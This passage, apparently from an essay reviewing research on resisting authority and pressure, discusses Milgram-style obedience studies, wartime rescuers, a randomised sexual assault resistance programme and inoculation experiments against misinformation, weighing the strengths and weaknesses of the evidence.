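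Moral conviction had a small effect compared with pressure from the group. The average student scored 3.71 for conviction and shifted by 2.1 points. On these figures, a student with the maximum conviction score of 5 and average opposition to torture would still have shifted by about 1.7 points, ending up at about −0.6. Adding conviction to the analysis explained only another 2% of the variation in what students told the group.

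One half-hearted ally had a larger effect. When the third group member slightly opposed torture, students moved 0.86 points less, about as much as we would expect from an extra 2.7 points of moral conviction. Conviction made about the same difference with or without an ally. As with authoritarianism in Palermo, changing who else was present had a larger effect than a large difference between individuals.

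Because private answers stayed close to public ones, Aramovich and colleagues conclude that the group changed what many students really thought. But the students gave their private answers moments after their public ones, while still expecting to meet the group, so they may have wanted to be consistent.

The study also had no comparison group that answered a second time without seeing anyone else's opinion. All the students started out opposed to torture, so some would probably have drifted towards the middle anyway. People with weak convictions may have less stable opinions in general, in which case part of the apparent resistance among those with strong convictions would have appeared even without a majority to resist.

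The experiment is still useful evidence about conviction because the researchers measured it before the pressure began, whereas most questionnaires in obedience research came afterwards. But the students only had to state an opinion to their peers. Nobody ordered them to do anything, and nobody would suffer if they gave in. The experiment therefore doesn't show that moral conviction also helps people refuse orders, though it is reasonable to think it does.

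### Identifying with the experimenter or the victim

Moral commitment might also lead people to obey. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, argue that many of Milgram's participants continued because they believed they were doing something good. (Alexander Haslam is not the Nick Haslam who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*.) On their account, participants had to choose between two people making opposite moral demands. Those who identified with the experimenter and his science continued, and those who identified with the learner stopped. Haslam and Reicher call the first group "engaged followers", whereas Milgram thought they had handed over their judgement to an authority.

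If they are right, knowing how moral someone is won't help much in predicting whether they will refuse. A person with strong principles could continue out of commitment to science or refuse out of commitment to the learner.

Reicher, Haslam and Smith tested this account in 2012 by asking social psychologists and students to estimate how strongly a teacher would identify with the experimenter and with the learner in 15 of Milgram's conditions. More participants had gone to the highest shock in the conditions where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter. This fits the theory, but the ratings came from outsiders half a century later, and the psychologists among them probably knew some of Milgram's results. The test also compares conditions rather than individuals, so it may help explain why obedience was lower when the learner was a friend, but not why one man stopped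 and another in the same condition went on.

Haslam and Reicher also rely on people's responses to the experimenter's prods, writing that people tended to continue when he appealed to the needs of the experiment but typically refused when he told them they had no other choice. However, only people who had already resisted the other three prods heard this last prod, and the usual prod, "Please continue", gives no scientific reason.

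Fewer people obeyed when Milgram ran the experiment in an ordinary commercial office instead of at Yale. Haslam and Reicher point out that this fits their theory, since people should identify less with research done in such an office. But it fits Milgram's own explanation equally well, because the office also has less authority than a famous university.

Caspar's experiments with real shocks provide better support, because people who were told the shocks had a scientific purpose refused about half as often as those who were not. People seem to continue partly for the sake of the study. But a small payment reduced refusals almost as much, so people don't have to believe in a noble cause to continue.

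Haslam and Reicher think some of the best evidence is what participants wrote to Milgram after the study. One typical participant wrote, "I am happy to have been of service", and urged him to continue his experiments as long as good could come of them. By then, however, Milgram had explained the study and praised their contribution to science, and participants who had just learned that they were willing to electrocute a stranger had a strong reason to accept a flattering explanation.

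Interviews that Milgram's staff recorded immediately after the sessions give a different picture. Hollander and Turowetz (2017) analysed them in *Normalizing trust*. Participants explained that they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm, and few mentioned a commitment to science. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, also contrasts these immediate answers with the later surveys, which participants completed well after the debriefing.

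In an article for Hachette Learning, which publishes magazines for students, Hollander and Turowetz suggest that obedient participants were confused because the experimenter told them to go on while the learner demanded that they stop, and that they dealt with this by acting as if everything was normal and the learner was not really being harmed. They may have done this without having worked out that the shocks were fake.

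Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, accept that few participants talked about science but deny that this contradicts their theory of engaged followership. They have a point, since people often trust someone because they feel on the same side, and may not mention a cause they take for granted. Hollander and Turowetz (2018) call engaged followership the most important current explanation of obedience in Milgram's experiments, but remain dissatisfied with it.

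The theory becomes hard to test if "I did it for science" and "I trusted him" both count as evidence for it. But the two explanations predict different behaviour. People who continue because they trust the experimenter should stop once they are convinced that the learner is in real danger, while people devoted to the cause might accept some danger for the sake of progress. Researchers could also separate the two by giving some participants a careful experimenter with a trivial purpose and others a careless experimenter with an important one.

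The interviews aren't reliable evidence of what people were thinking either. *Just following orders?* (2018) analyses the same kind of recordings and reports that when the interviewer pressed participants to account for their behaviour, they emphasised that they had been obeying. On this view, they were using obedience to justify what they did rather than reporting what they had thought at the time. Statements of trust, such as "I knew he wouldn't let me hurt anyone", could also be justifications.

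Participants' behaviour during the session is more reliable evidence than what they said afterwards. Someone committed to the science should have run the memory test carefully, but obedient participants often read out the next question while the learner was screaming, when he would have had little chance of hearing it. This doesn't fit well with Haslam and Reicher's description of followers who work energetically for the cause, although frightened people can do a job badly even when they believe in it.

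The other half of the theory, that people refuse when they side with the victim, fits the recordings better. In Hollander's earlier analysis, only people who later refused spoke to the learner. Most people also stopped when the learner was a friend or relative, although the amateur acting in that condition makes the result hard to interpret. Neither result proves that identifying with the learner caused anyone to refuse, and nobody asked the participants during the session whose side they were on.

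Identification can also help people resist as a group. In the BBC Prison Study, Haslam and Reicher randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners but, unlike Philip Zimbardo in his Stanford Prison Experiment, took no leading role. The prisoners came to see themselves as a group, challenged the guards and set up a more equal system. Later, a committed group plotted to replace that system with a much harsher one. This was a single study, but it suggests that loyalty to a group can support resistance or tyranny, depending on what the group wants.

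### Wartime rescuers

In all these experiments, participants faced very little harm for refusing. The people who hid Jews in German-occupied Europe risked their lives, and many had to keep up the deception for months or years. Their actions show that some people will defy an authority that really can punish them, which no ethical experiment could test.

Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed known rescuers to find out what had made them help. Interviews like these can show how people became involved and what they thought they were doing, but they can't establish that a moral commitment was the cause. If eight out of ten rescuers said they were brought up to care about strangers, we couldn't tell whether that upbringing made a difference without knowing how many of their neighbours who did not help would say the same.

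Comparing rescuers with people who did not help is therefore better, but it leaves two problems. Rescuers usually needed an opportunity, such as a spare room or someone asking for help at the door, and people who never had one may have been just as willing to help. The interviews also took place long after the war. Someone who has risked their life for a stranger may come to see themselves as a moral person because of it, and decades of being thanked would strengthen that view.

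Conviction is also hard to separate from social support in the case of Le Chambon-sur-Lignon, a French village whose residents sheltered Jews during the occupation. The villagers may have had unusually strong convictions, but they also had neighbours who were doing the same thing and could be trusted to keep quiet. In the laboratory, two dissenting companions were enough to make most people refuse, so a whole village of them might have drawn in people with ordinary principles. We would need to know what the villagers were like before the first refugees arrived, but nobody measured their moral identity at the time.

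## Does practising refusal make people refuse?

People who hid Jews during the Second World War had to keep defying the authorities for as long as they hid them. Refusing once may have made it easier to refuse again. If so, rehearsed refusal (practising the words or the act beforehand) might make people better at refusing.

In the remaining condition of their writing task, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo tested whether one refusal leads to another. Each student arrived to find a professor in the room instead of the experimenter. The professor explained that he was lending his office to a colleague, who was on his way. A couple of minutes later, he said he wanted to file a defamation complaint against another colleague and needed witnesses. He admitted that she hadn't really done anything to him, but said she was very smart and might become an obstacle to his career. He asked the student, as a favour,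 to declare that she had defamed him in public, and offered to help with the wording.

Nearly everyone refused the professor, who then left. The experimenter came in and made his usual request for an enthusiastic message about sensory deprivation. Of the 100 students who had just refused the professor, 42 also refused the experimenter, compared with 21 of 100 in the control condition, an increase of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 34). After adjusting for authoritarianism, the odds of refusing were 2.6 times as high as in the control condition. Scoring about 24 points lower on the authoritarianism scale would raise the odds by the same amount (ln 2.60 / 0.040 ≈ 24).

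Five other students agreed to testify, and the researchers left them out. Dropping them after random assignment could distort the comparison, because they were probably unusually obedient and the control group still contained students like them. But it hardly matters here, because even if all five had written the message, 42 of 105 students (40%) would have refused.

The other 58 students had refused to help frame an innocent woman, but within minutes they agreed to help hide a danger from their fellow students. A student's own earlier refusal also had much less effect than the presence of two rebels, which raised the refusal rate to 76%.

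About 95% of students refused the professor, but 79% of the control group did what the experimenter asked. Both men had status and asked for something plainly wrong. The professor may have been easier to refuse because the students hadn't signed up for his project or taken his money, and because false testimony could have got them into trouble.

### Consistency, practice or suspicion

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo based this condition on the rule "Be consistent with what you have already done." On this account, students who had just refused one unethical request saw themselves as people who refuse such requests, and acted accordingly.

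Practice is another possibility. The students had worked out how to refuse an academic in person, and had seen that he did not retaliate. If people obey partly because they fear an awkward conversation, getting through one might make the next less frightening.

The professor may also have made the students wary. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo suggest that the first refusal may have prompted critical thinking, but hearing the professor's request might have done that even if the students had never had to answer it. The professor wanted to harm someone for the sake of his career, and students who had just heard this were well placed to notice that the experimenter had the same priorities.

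The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every student both heard the professor's request and refused it. Researchers could have some students overhear the professor asking somebody else. If these students refused the experimenter as often as those who had refused the professor, suspicion would be enough to explain the result. Researchers could also follow the professor's request with a reasonable one. Students who were just being consistent, or who had got into the habit of saying no, might refuse that too, which would be a serious drawback for any training based on practice.

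Even if practice was the cause, the experiment shows only that its effect lasted a few minutes, in the same room.

### Twelve hours of practice

*Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side'* (University of Wisconsin-Madison, 2015) suggests that teaching people the ways of resisting that Hollander found in Milgram's recordings might help them stand up to an unethical order. Charlene Senn, a psychologist at the University of Windsor in Canada, developed a training programme for resisting a different kind of pressure. It prepares women at university to resist sexual assault, mainly by men they know.

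Senn, Eliasziw and colleagues (2015), in *Efficacy of a Sexual Assault Resistance Program for University Women*, report a trial with 893 first-year students at three Canadian universities. They randomly assigned 451 of the women to a programme called Enhanced Assess, Acknowledge, Act. The women took its four three-hour units over one weekend or four weeks, in groups of about nine.

In the first unit, women learned to recognise signs of danger in a man's behaviour and in the situation, such as being alone with him. In the second, they practised resisting verbal pressure and discussed the feelings that make it hard to resist someone they know. The third included two hours of self-defence training against larger attackers. In the fourth, they talked about what they wanted from sex and relationships and practised saying so. The facilitators used role-play, written scenarios and recordings, and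 taught that a man who commits an assault is entirely responsible for it.

The other 442 women attended a session of about 15 minutes. A research assistant invited them to take brochures on sexual assault and offered to answer questions, which was roughly what universities normally provided.

The researchers then surveyed all the women about specific experiences, so they could count something as rape even if the woman did not call it that. "Coercion" here means a man used pressure or manipulation, such as threatening to end the relationship, but not force or threats of force, to obtain sex the woman did not want. The figures in the table come from Senn, Eliasziw and colleagues (2017), in *Secondary and 2-Year Outcomes of a Sexual Assault Resistance Program*, who followed the women for up to two years. Each cell gives the figure for the programme group first, then the brochure group.

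| Women reporting at least one | By 6 months | By 1 year | By 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed rape | 2.7% / 6.4% | 5.2% / 9.8% | 8.1% / 11.8% |
| Attempted rape | 2.0% / 7.1% | 3.4% / 9.3% | 4.9% / 13.5% |
| Coercion | 8.0% / 11.1% | 10.7% / 14.1% | 13.1% / 17.8% |
| Attempted coercion | 10.2% / 17.9% | 15.0% / 23.5% | 17.6% / 27.4% |
| Unwanted sexual contact | 20.2% / 33.6% | 27.0% / 42.0% | 33.4% / 47.9% |

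Over one year, the risk of completed rape was 46% lower in the programme group, and the risk of attempted rape was 63% lower. For every 22 women who took the programme, about one fewer experienced a completed rape that year. The 95% confidence interval for the 46% reduction is 7% to 69%, so the true benefit could be slight or very large.

These are big effects for twelve hours of teaching, and random assignment makes them far better evidence than comparing women who chose to take a course with women who didn't. The main weakness is that the women reported their own experiences and knew which group they were in. Trained women might have reported fewer assaults because they felt they should have been able to resist, or more of them because the programme had taught them to recognise assault. The researchers raise both possibilities and can't rule out either.

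The trial did not measure refusal directly. A man may rape a woman who has clearly refused, and a woman who leaves a party early may never need to refuse. The definition of rape also includes assaults on women too drunk or drugged to resist. The results show that trained women were safer, but not how many of them refused.

Coercion is the outcome closest to an obedience experiment, because the man keeps pressing without using force, much as Milgram's experimenter did. It is also the outcome with the weakest evidence of a benefit. Coercion was about a quarter less common in the programme group throughout, but that difference could be due to chance. Attempted coercion, where the man tried and failed, did fall reliably. Senn and colleagues point out that coercion is more common in long relationships, and the programme concentrated on acquaintances and new partners.

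It is also unclear how much the programme protected women who had been raped before from completed rape. Among these women, 17.1% of the programme group reported a completed rape within the year, compared with 22.8% of the brochure group. Among women who had not been raped before, the rates were 1.8% and 5.8%. The researchers found no reliable difference in benefit between women with and without a history of rape, but this does not show that both benefited. Taken alone, the result for women with a history of rape is compatible with anything from a 59% reduction in risk to a 35% increase.

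### How long did it last?

The benefit lasted longer for attempted rape than for completed rape. By two years, the reduction in completed rape had shrunk to 31% and could have been due to chance.

The table shows that the gap in completed rape was already 3.7 percentage points after six months, reached 4.6 after a year and was back to 3.7 after two. In the second year, another 2.9% of the programme group reported a first completed rape since joining the study, compared with 2.0% of the brochure group. That difference is too small to mean much, but it gives no sign that the programme was still preventing completed rapes. The corresponding figures for attempted rape were 1.5% and 4.2%, so the programme group continued to do better on that measure.

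The second-year figures are less certain than the others, because the researchers could afford to send the two-year survey to only about half of the women. The researchers suggest that women may need a booster session in the second year. They also mention evidence that boyfriends become more likely to be the perpetrators as women progress through university, so the women may have faced situations they had practised less.

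Two years is still a long time for such an effect compared with the five earlier programmes for women that Senn and colleagues describe. The first reduced completed rape over nine weeks, but only among women with no history of victimisation. Three of the next four produced no reliable reduction, and the effect of the other did not last beyond two months.

The new programme was longer than these, had more practice exercises, and added the unit on sex and relationships. It also spent less time on "assertive communication" and more on what to do when the man persists.

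That last change seems especially relevant to obedience. Some of Milgram's participants told the experimenter that they wanted to stop, but still went to the end. They had managed a first refusal, and a lesson in polite assertiveness might have taught them little more than that. They still needed to refuse a second and third time. The programme trains this kind of persistence by having women practise stepping up their resistance until they are safe.

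### Confidence is easier to change than conduct

Programmes against sexual violence generally change what people think more than what they do, so a course can leave people feeling capable without making them more likely to act. Brecklin (2008), in *Evaluation Outcomes of Self-Defense Training for Women*, reviewed 20 studies and concluded that any gain in assertiveness may be short-lived. The outcomes she reviewed were mostly feelings and abilities, such as self-esteem, anxiety and physical competence.

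The Canadian trial measured confidence, answers about imagined situations and real experiences. Of the three, confidence rose most clearly. On a scale from 9 to 63, women in the programme group rated their ability to defend themselves at 44.0 before the programme and 53.6 a week after it. The brochure group went from 44.9 to 47.2. Two years later, the scores were 51.3 and 47.9, so about half of the gap between the groups remained.

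The women also had to say what they would do if a man they knew tried to force them to have sex. A week after the programme, 77% of those who had taken it mentioned forceful physical resistance, compared with 44% of the brochure group. After two years the figures were 72% and 46%. The women who took the programme had remembered what they learned, but their answers, like those of the students who only read about the writing task, can't show what they would do under pressure.

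Students' confidence and knowledge held up well in the second year, even though the programme no longer seemed to be preventing completed rapes. A university that surveyed only students' confidence would have concluded that the programme was still working.

Recognising danger was harder to teach, or at least harder to measure. A week after the programme, women who had taken it were slightly better than those who had not at seeing where a written encounter was heading. At six months and a year, the researchers used a different test. Women read an account line by line and marked where they would feel uncomfortable and where they would leave, and the two groups did equally well. Senn and colleagues suspect that this was because their survey included questions about sexual assault just before the test, which put everyone on the alert. They may be right, but the skill may also have faded.

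Confidence and intentions have some value as predictors. Crann, Senn and colleagues (2021), in *I Felt Powerful and Confident*, describe earlier research in which women said how they would respond to an assault and then reported about two months later what had happened. Those who had intended to resist forcefully, or felt more confident that they could, were more likely to have resisted assertively. Women who knew the man were more likely to have used milder methods.

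In *Testing a Model of How a Sexual Assault Resistance Education Program*, a later analysis of the Canadian trial, Senn, Eliasziw and colleagues (2020) tested whether changes measured after one week could explain the reduction in assaults. They compared trained and untrained women who had similar scores for recognising risk, confidence in self-defence, and willingness to resist directly in an imagined situation. If the programme works by improving these scores, the two groups should have been assaulted at similar rates.

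The programme's effect fell from a 45% reduction to a 3% reduction for completed rape, and from 59% to 20% for attempted rape. Senn and colleagues calculate that the three changes together account for 95% of the effect on completed rape and 76% of the effect on attempted rape. These percentages come from the logarithms of the risks, so simple subtraction won't reproduce them.

The 95% figure is less conclusive than it sounds, because the researchers randomly assigned women to the programme but could not randomly assign confidence or alertness. A woman who feels able to defend herself may also have more reliable friends or spend less time with dangerous men, and these could be the reasons she is safer. The analysis also rests on only 52 women who reported a completed rape and 43 who reported an attempted one. The three scores overlap too much to rank confidently, but willingness to resist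 directly was the only one with a reliable separate link to both outcomes. This mildly supports the idea that rehearsing resistance matters.

### What women used

Crann and colleagues asked the women who had taken the programme whether they had used what they learned. Over two years, 190 of 445 (43%) said they had used it to protect themselves at least once, typically about three times. Of these, 149 said their efforts had always succeeded, 30 reported both successes and failures, and seven reported only failures.

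This success rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because there was no comparison group and a woman who leaves early can't know what would have happened if she had stayed. The women's descriptions of what they did are more useful. Of the 185 who gave one, 88 watched for signs of danger, 83 left before a situation became threatening, and 51 relied on other people, mostly female friends. Fewer women forcefully resisted an immediate threat; 42 reported physical resistance, such as pushing or hitting, and 14 reported shouting or something similar.

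So the skills that most resemble open refusal were not the ones the women used most. Many acted before they needed to refuse anything forcefully. One woman had been accepting lifts to university from a man who made her uneasy. After the programme, she told him her family would drive her, and took the bus. This was a sensible way to stay safe, although by the strict definition used in obedience research, she openly refused only the lifts, not whatever she feared he might do, and she gave a false reason.

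People under orders can sometimes do the same. A student who realises early that an experimenter is dishonest can leave before being asked to do anything. The teachers in Milgram's experiments could have left when they first saw the labels on the shock generator, though few had reason yet to think the learner would want to stop.

### What the programme includes besides practice

The trial compared twelve hours of teaching, discussion, practice and company with 15 minutes of brochures, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from practice. Senn and colleagues call for research to find out which parts are essential. The obvious experiment would give another group twelve hours of the same teaching and discussion without the practice.

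By two years, 7.4% of the women who attended at least three units had reported a completed rape, compared with 15.4% of those who attended fewer, but attendance may not explain the difference. It could easily be chance, since few women attended fewer than three units. Women with a history of rape were also more likely to miss units, and they were already at higher risk.

The rest of the programme probably matters, partly because people can't use a rehearsed refusal until they realise they need it. Danger from an acquaintance is hard to see because it usually develops gradually during a date, a party or an evening of studying. Milgram's participants had a similar problem, and practising the words "I won't do this" would not have taught them when to say it.

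People also have to believe that refusing is acceptable. According to Crann and colleagues, many women have learned to put other people's feelings and the relationship ahead of their own safety. This resembles the fear of seeming rude that Milgram thought kept people at the shock generator. The programme discusses these feelings and challenges the idea that women bring rape on themselves. Agreement with that idea fell sharply among women who took the programme and was still lower than in the brochure group two years later. In the 2020 analysis, however, changes in such beliefs had no direct link with fewer assaults. At most they seem to have helped women recognise danger.

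The group itself may have made refusal seem normal rather than strange or hysterical, because each woman spent twelve hours with about eight others who were all practising how to refuse. This is my interpretation, as the trial didn't measure it, but it would fit the effect of the two rebels in Palermo.

Friends provided more practical support. One woman and her friends stayed near each other when they went dancing, and shook their heads to signal that they needed help getting away from a man. Another brought a friend to a first date. Someone with an arrangement like this has agreed in advance what will happen and doesn't have to rely on her own nerve in the moment. By contrast, the teachers in most of Milgram's conditions faced the experimenter alone.

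### Does it work elsewhere?

The evidence since the original trial is mostly favourable. Peitzmeier, Senn and colleagues (2025), in *An Internet-Delivered Sexual Assault Resistance Intervention for Undergraduate Women (The IDEA3 Trial)*, report on a study of a more varied group of students at five universities that ran the programme themselves. It also found fewer completed rapes among women who attended than among women who signed up but didn't come. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this study is weaker evidence than the original trial.

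The benefits may also extend beyond what the women practised. *A Successful Sexual Assault Resistance Program Also Reduced Intimate Partner Violence* (Barata, Samardzic and colleagues, 2025) found less violence by partners among women who had taken the programme. Peitzmeier and colleagues estimated that it reduced non-sexual violence by more than half for at least a year. Because the programme concentrates on sexual assault, these results suggest that women learned something more general than a set of responses to particular scenes. For example, they may have become quicker to leave a controlling man or less likely to start seeing one.

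Peitzmeier's team is now testing an online version that keeps the live groups and the twelve hours. Women attend in pairs, both for support and to have someone to practise self-defence with. The team plans to recruit 1,920 students at six universities in Canada and the United States, and to compare the programme with a one-hour workshop on consent. By August 2025, 683 had joined, and data collection is due to end in May 2027. The trial will test whether the programme works online and in another country, but it won't isolate the effect of practice, because the comparison group again gets far less time.

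This evidence doesn't directly show whether training would help someone refuse a harmful order. A woman resisting an assault is protecting herself, knows that what the man wants is bad for her, and usually isn't under his official authority. The "teacher" in a Milgram experiment would be protecting a stranger by defying an experimenter who seems to know more than the teacher does. Practice may help people do what they already want to do without making them more willing to take a risk for somebody else.

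A nurse who has to contradict a surgeon, or a police officer who has to restrain a colleague, must go on working with that person afterwards. They would need to practise with someone who outranks them or belongs to their own team, has a plausible reason for what he is doing, and doesn't give way at the first objection.

The writing task would be a good way to test such training. One group of students could practise refusing dishonest requests from people in charge, while another spends the same time discussing why such requests are wrong. Some months later, an experimenter with no apparent connection to the course would ask each student, alone, to write the message. A third group could receive an equally inconvenient but honest request, to check that the training hadn't just taught people to refuse requests in general.

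## Does a warning or a weakened attack protect people against the real one?

A rehearsed refusal only helps people who notice when they need it, which is why the Canadian programme spent its first three hours on signs of danger. Warning people about a kind of pressure is much quicker than having them practise resisting it, and some of the warnings psychologists have tested take 90 seconds. But most of this research measures what people believe or how they judge a message, and very little tests whether they refuse an order.

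### McGuire's inoculation theory

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire compared persuasion to infection. A vaccine prepares the body for a germ by exposing it to a weakened one, and McGuire thought that hearing a weakened argument against a belief might similarly prepare people to resist a stronger one.

McGuire's theory starts with beliefs that people have never had to defend. He used truisms, such as the idea that people should brush their teeth after every meal, which almost everyone agreed with and hardly anyone had heard an argument against. He expected such beliefs to be fragile, because people had no answers ready and had never felt they needed any.

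Inoculation begins with a warning that someone will attack a belief the participants hold. The warning should make them feel threatened and give them a reason to prepare. Next they read a weakened attack, such as a short claim that frequent brushing damages the teeth, followed by a refutation. Seeing one objection fail may prompt them to think of answers to others. Researchers later present the full attack and check whether it changes inoculated people's beliefs less than other people's.

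McGuire argued that inoculation protects people against new arguments as well as the ones they have already seen, and Banas and Rains confirmed this in a 2010 meta-analysis of many experiments. This suggests that people do more than memorise the answers they were given. Such protection would be useful against an authority, since nobody can predict everything he might say.

Protection may also spread to other topics. *Examining the "Blanket of Protection" Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) tested this with attacks on people's views about three topics that the inoculation had not covered. On two of the three, inoculated people changed their minds less than a control group did. They also felt more threatened and came up with more counterarguments, and the counterarguments seem to account for most of the protection.

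Most people would agree that you shouldn't torture a stranger because a scientist tells you to, and few of Milgram's participants can ever have had to defend that view. This makes it close to one of McGuire's truisms. Inoculation protects beliefs, but the obedient participants who told the experimenter they wanted to stop seem to have kept this one, so they needed help acting on it rather than protecting it.

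Inoculation might therefore work better if it dealt with the experimenter's arguments. Participants could learn beforehand that he has no power to make them continue, even though he will say the experiment requires it. None of the experiments below tried this.

### Teaching people to spot a false authority

Sagarin, Cialdini, Rice and Serna studied something closer to obedience in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002). They taught people to spot illegitimate authority in advertisements, such as medical advice from an actor who only plays a doctor on television.

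In the first of three studies, the training made advertisements with a false authority less persuasive. In the second, this resistance lasted and extended to new examples. Resistance was strongest in the third, when the researchers also showed participants that they had been fooled.

The paper's title suggests why this helped. People who think advertising works only on others can agree with everything in a lesson about its tricks and still see no need to check the next advertisement. Finding out they have been fooled gives them a reason to check. In McGuire's terms, the explanation gave them a refutation, and learning they were vulnerable made the threat feel real.

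Obedience research has found the same overconfidence. Far more students said they would refuse the writing task than actually refused. A lecture on the dangers of obedience might do little for students who are sure they would refuse. To convince them otherwise, a teacher might have to get them to obey a bad order first, which would be hard to justify unless the order was as mild as the one in the writing task.

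A later chapter on three of these advertising studies, which the Stanford Center on Longevity summarises, reports that the researchers wanted to make people less gullible but unexpectedly found it far easier to get them to stop ignoring genuine experts, such as the US Surgeon General. This may be because people can accept a message by following an easy rule, whereas resisting one takes continued effort.

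Training people to check an authority's credentials may not help them refuse harmful orders. Milgram's experimenter appeared to be a real scientist doing research at Yale, so participants with this training would probably have trusted him. If the training also made them more willing to listen to genuine experts, they might have become more obedient. They needed to question what he was asking them to do, however well qualified he seemed.

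### Ninety-second videos

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, taught people to recognise manipulation techniques rather than particular false claims. They made five short animated videos, each about one technique, such as scapegoating or the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. Each video gave a warning, explained what was wrong with the technique, and showed harmless examples, such as a scene from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

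The researchers tested each video on about 1,080 Americans, randomly assigning some to watch it and the others to watch a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts. For each post, participants were randomly shown either a manipulative version or a neutral one of similar length and content. The researchers measured "discernment", the difference between people's average ratings of manipulative and neutral posts.

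The table shows how much better the viewers did than the control group, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). With an effect of 0.5, a randomly chosen viewer would do better than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 64% of the time. With an effect of 0.2, that falls to about 56%.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
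| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.11 (could be chance) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The average effect falls from 0.50 for recognising a technique to 0.21 for judging a post's trustworthiness and 0.17 for choosing what to share. The sharing figure is based on what people said they would share, so the effect on what they actually share could be even smaller.

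Roozenbeek's team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day of seeing one, some viewers were asked a single question about which technique a headline used. The researchers collected 22,632 answers, about half from similar users who had seen neither video. Those who had seen a video recognised the technique about 5% more often. This effect was slightly below the minimum the researchers had set in advance as worthwhile, but each view cost only about five cents.

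### Better judgement or more suspicion?

This kind of training may make people distrust everything. Someone who calls every post manipulative will catch all the manipulative ones but also reject all the honest ones.

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people can tell manipulative posts from honest ones and how readily they flag posts in general. Suppose we show someone 100 manipulative posts and 100 honest ones and count how many of each they flag as manipulative. The table gives invented results for one person before training and two possible results afterwards.

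| | Manipulative posts flagged | Honest posts flagged | Ability to tell them apart (*d′*) | Reluctance to flag (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| After, with better judgement | 69 | 14 | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| After, with more suspicion | 80 | 40 | 1.10 | −0.29 |

To calculate *d′*, we convert each percentage into a *z*-score, its position on a bell curve, and subtract the second from the first. Before training, 60% becomes 0.25 and 20% becomes −0.84, so *d′* is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1. The other measure, *c*, is the average of the two *z*-scores with its sign reversed.

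A person whose judgement improves catches more manipulative posts and wrongly flags fewer honest ones, whereas one who only becomes more suspicious flags 20 more of each and is no better at telling them apart. If the test contained only manipulative posts, the suspicious person would appear to have learned more, with 80 correct answers compared with 69 for the person with better judgement.

Every headline in the YouTube test used one of the techniques, so the test can't show whether viewers' judgement improved. Someone who had just watched a video about false dichotomies might have picked "false dichotomy" for any headline.

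The other experiments are good evidence against this objection because participants also rated neutral posts. If the videos had only made people more suspicious, they should have lowered trust in both kinds of post by about the same amount. Instead, viewers of four of the five videos showed a reliably larger difference in trust between the two kinds than the control group did. Roozenbeek and colleagues found this again when they repeated the emotional language experiment a year later.

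This reply isn't conclusive, because suspicion alone can sometimes widen the difference. Suppose a trusting person flags 20% of manipulative posts and 2.6% of honest ones, then becomes more suspicious and flags 60% and 20%. The difference grows from about 17 points to 40, but *d′* is 1.10 both times. The person flagged so few honest posts at first that a general increase in suspicion added more flags to the manipulative ones. Seven-point ratings are less prone to this problem than yes-or-no answers, but it can still arise when many ratings are near one end of the scale. Estimating *d′* directly would be a better test.

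The same distinction matters when people learn to refuse orders. A nurse who questions every instruction from a doctor may prevent some mistakes, but she will also delay a lot of treatment that patients need.

### How quickly does the protection fade?

For *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with 11,759 participants, following people for about a month. They tested a written message, a game and a video, and gave some participants a second dose, or booster, after eight or nine days.

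The written message was about a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are causing global warming. Participants estimated how much scientists agree, from 0 to 100%. Those who saw only the petition lowered their average estimate from 84% to 80%. Those who read the inoculation message before the petition raised theirs from 85% to 92%. Because their estimates rose, the message seems to have given them new information as well as protecting what they already believed.

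In the game, *Bad News*, players learn six common techniques for spreading misinformation by using them on a simulated social network. The video was the one about emotional language. The table shows the effects compared with a control group, again in standard deviations.

| Format | Straight away | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days, no booster | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
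| Written message | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Video | 0.30 | Not shown | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The written message lost about half its effect in the first eight days and much less over the next three weeks. Forgetting usually follows a similar curve. Maertens and colleagues found no sign that protection grew for a few days while people thought of more counterarguments, as some inoculation researchers had expected.

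The game had the largest effect at first, but that effect may have faded fastest. This would count against the idea that people remember best what they have actively done, though the formats also taught different things. The written message dealt with one specific claim, which was also used in the test, while players had to recognise six techniques in unfamiliar posts. An authority's arguments will rarely match the examples from a lesson, so the game may be the better guide to how long the effects of training against harmful orders would last.

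The paper's conclusions about how long the videos' effect lasts are inconsistent. According to the abstract, videos can still work after a month, but according to the discussion, the effect stopped being reliable within two weeks. The largest experiment that followed people for a month, with 2,220 participants, supports the longer estimate.

The evidence for boosters is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. People who read the written message twice did better after 29 days than those who read it once, but the difference could be due to chance. A second game had no reliable effect either.

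The video experiment compared three boosters. One group watched the original video again, another watched a reminder of how to spot emotional manipulation, and a third watched a warning about the danger of misinformation that did not re-explain the technique. After 29 days, the effect was 0.25 for the repeated video, 0.44 for the reminder and 0.26 for the warning, compared with 0.23 for people who had no booster. Only the reminder seems to have added much. The warning was meant to make people more motivated to defend themselves, but it did not.

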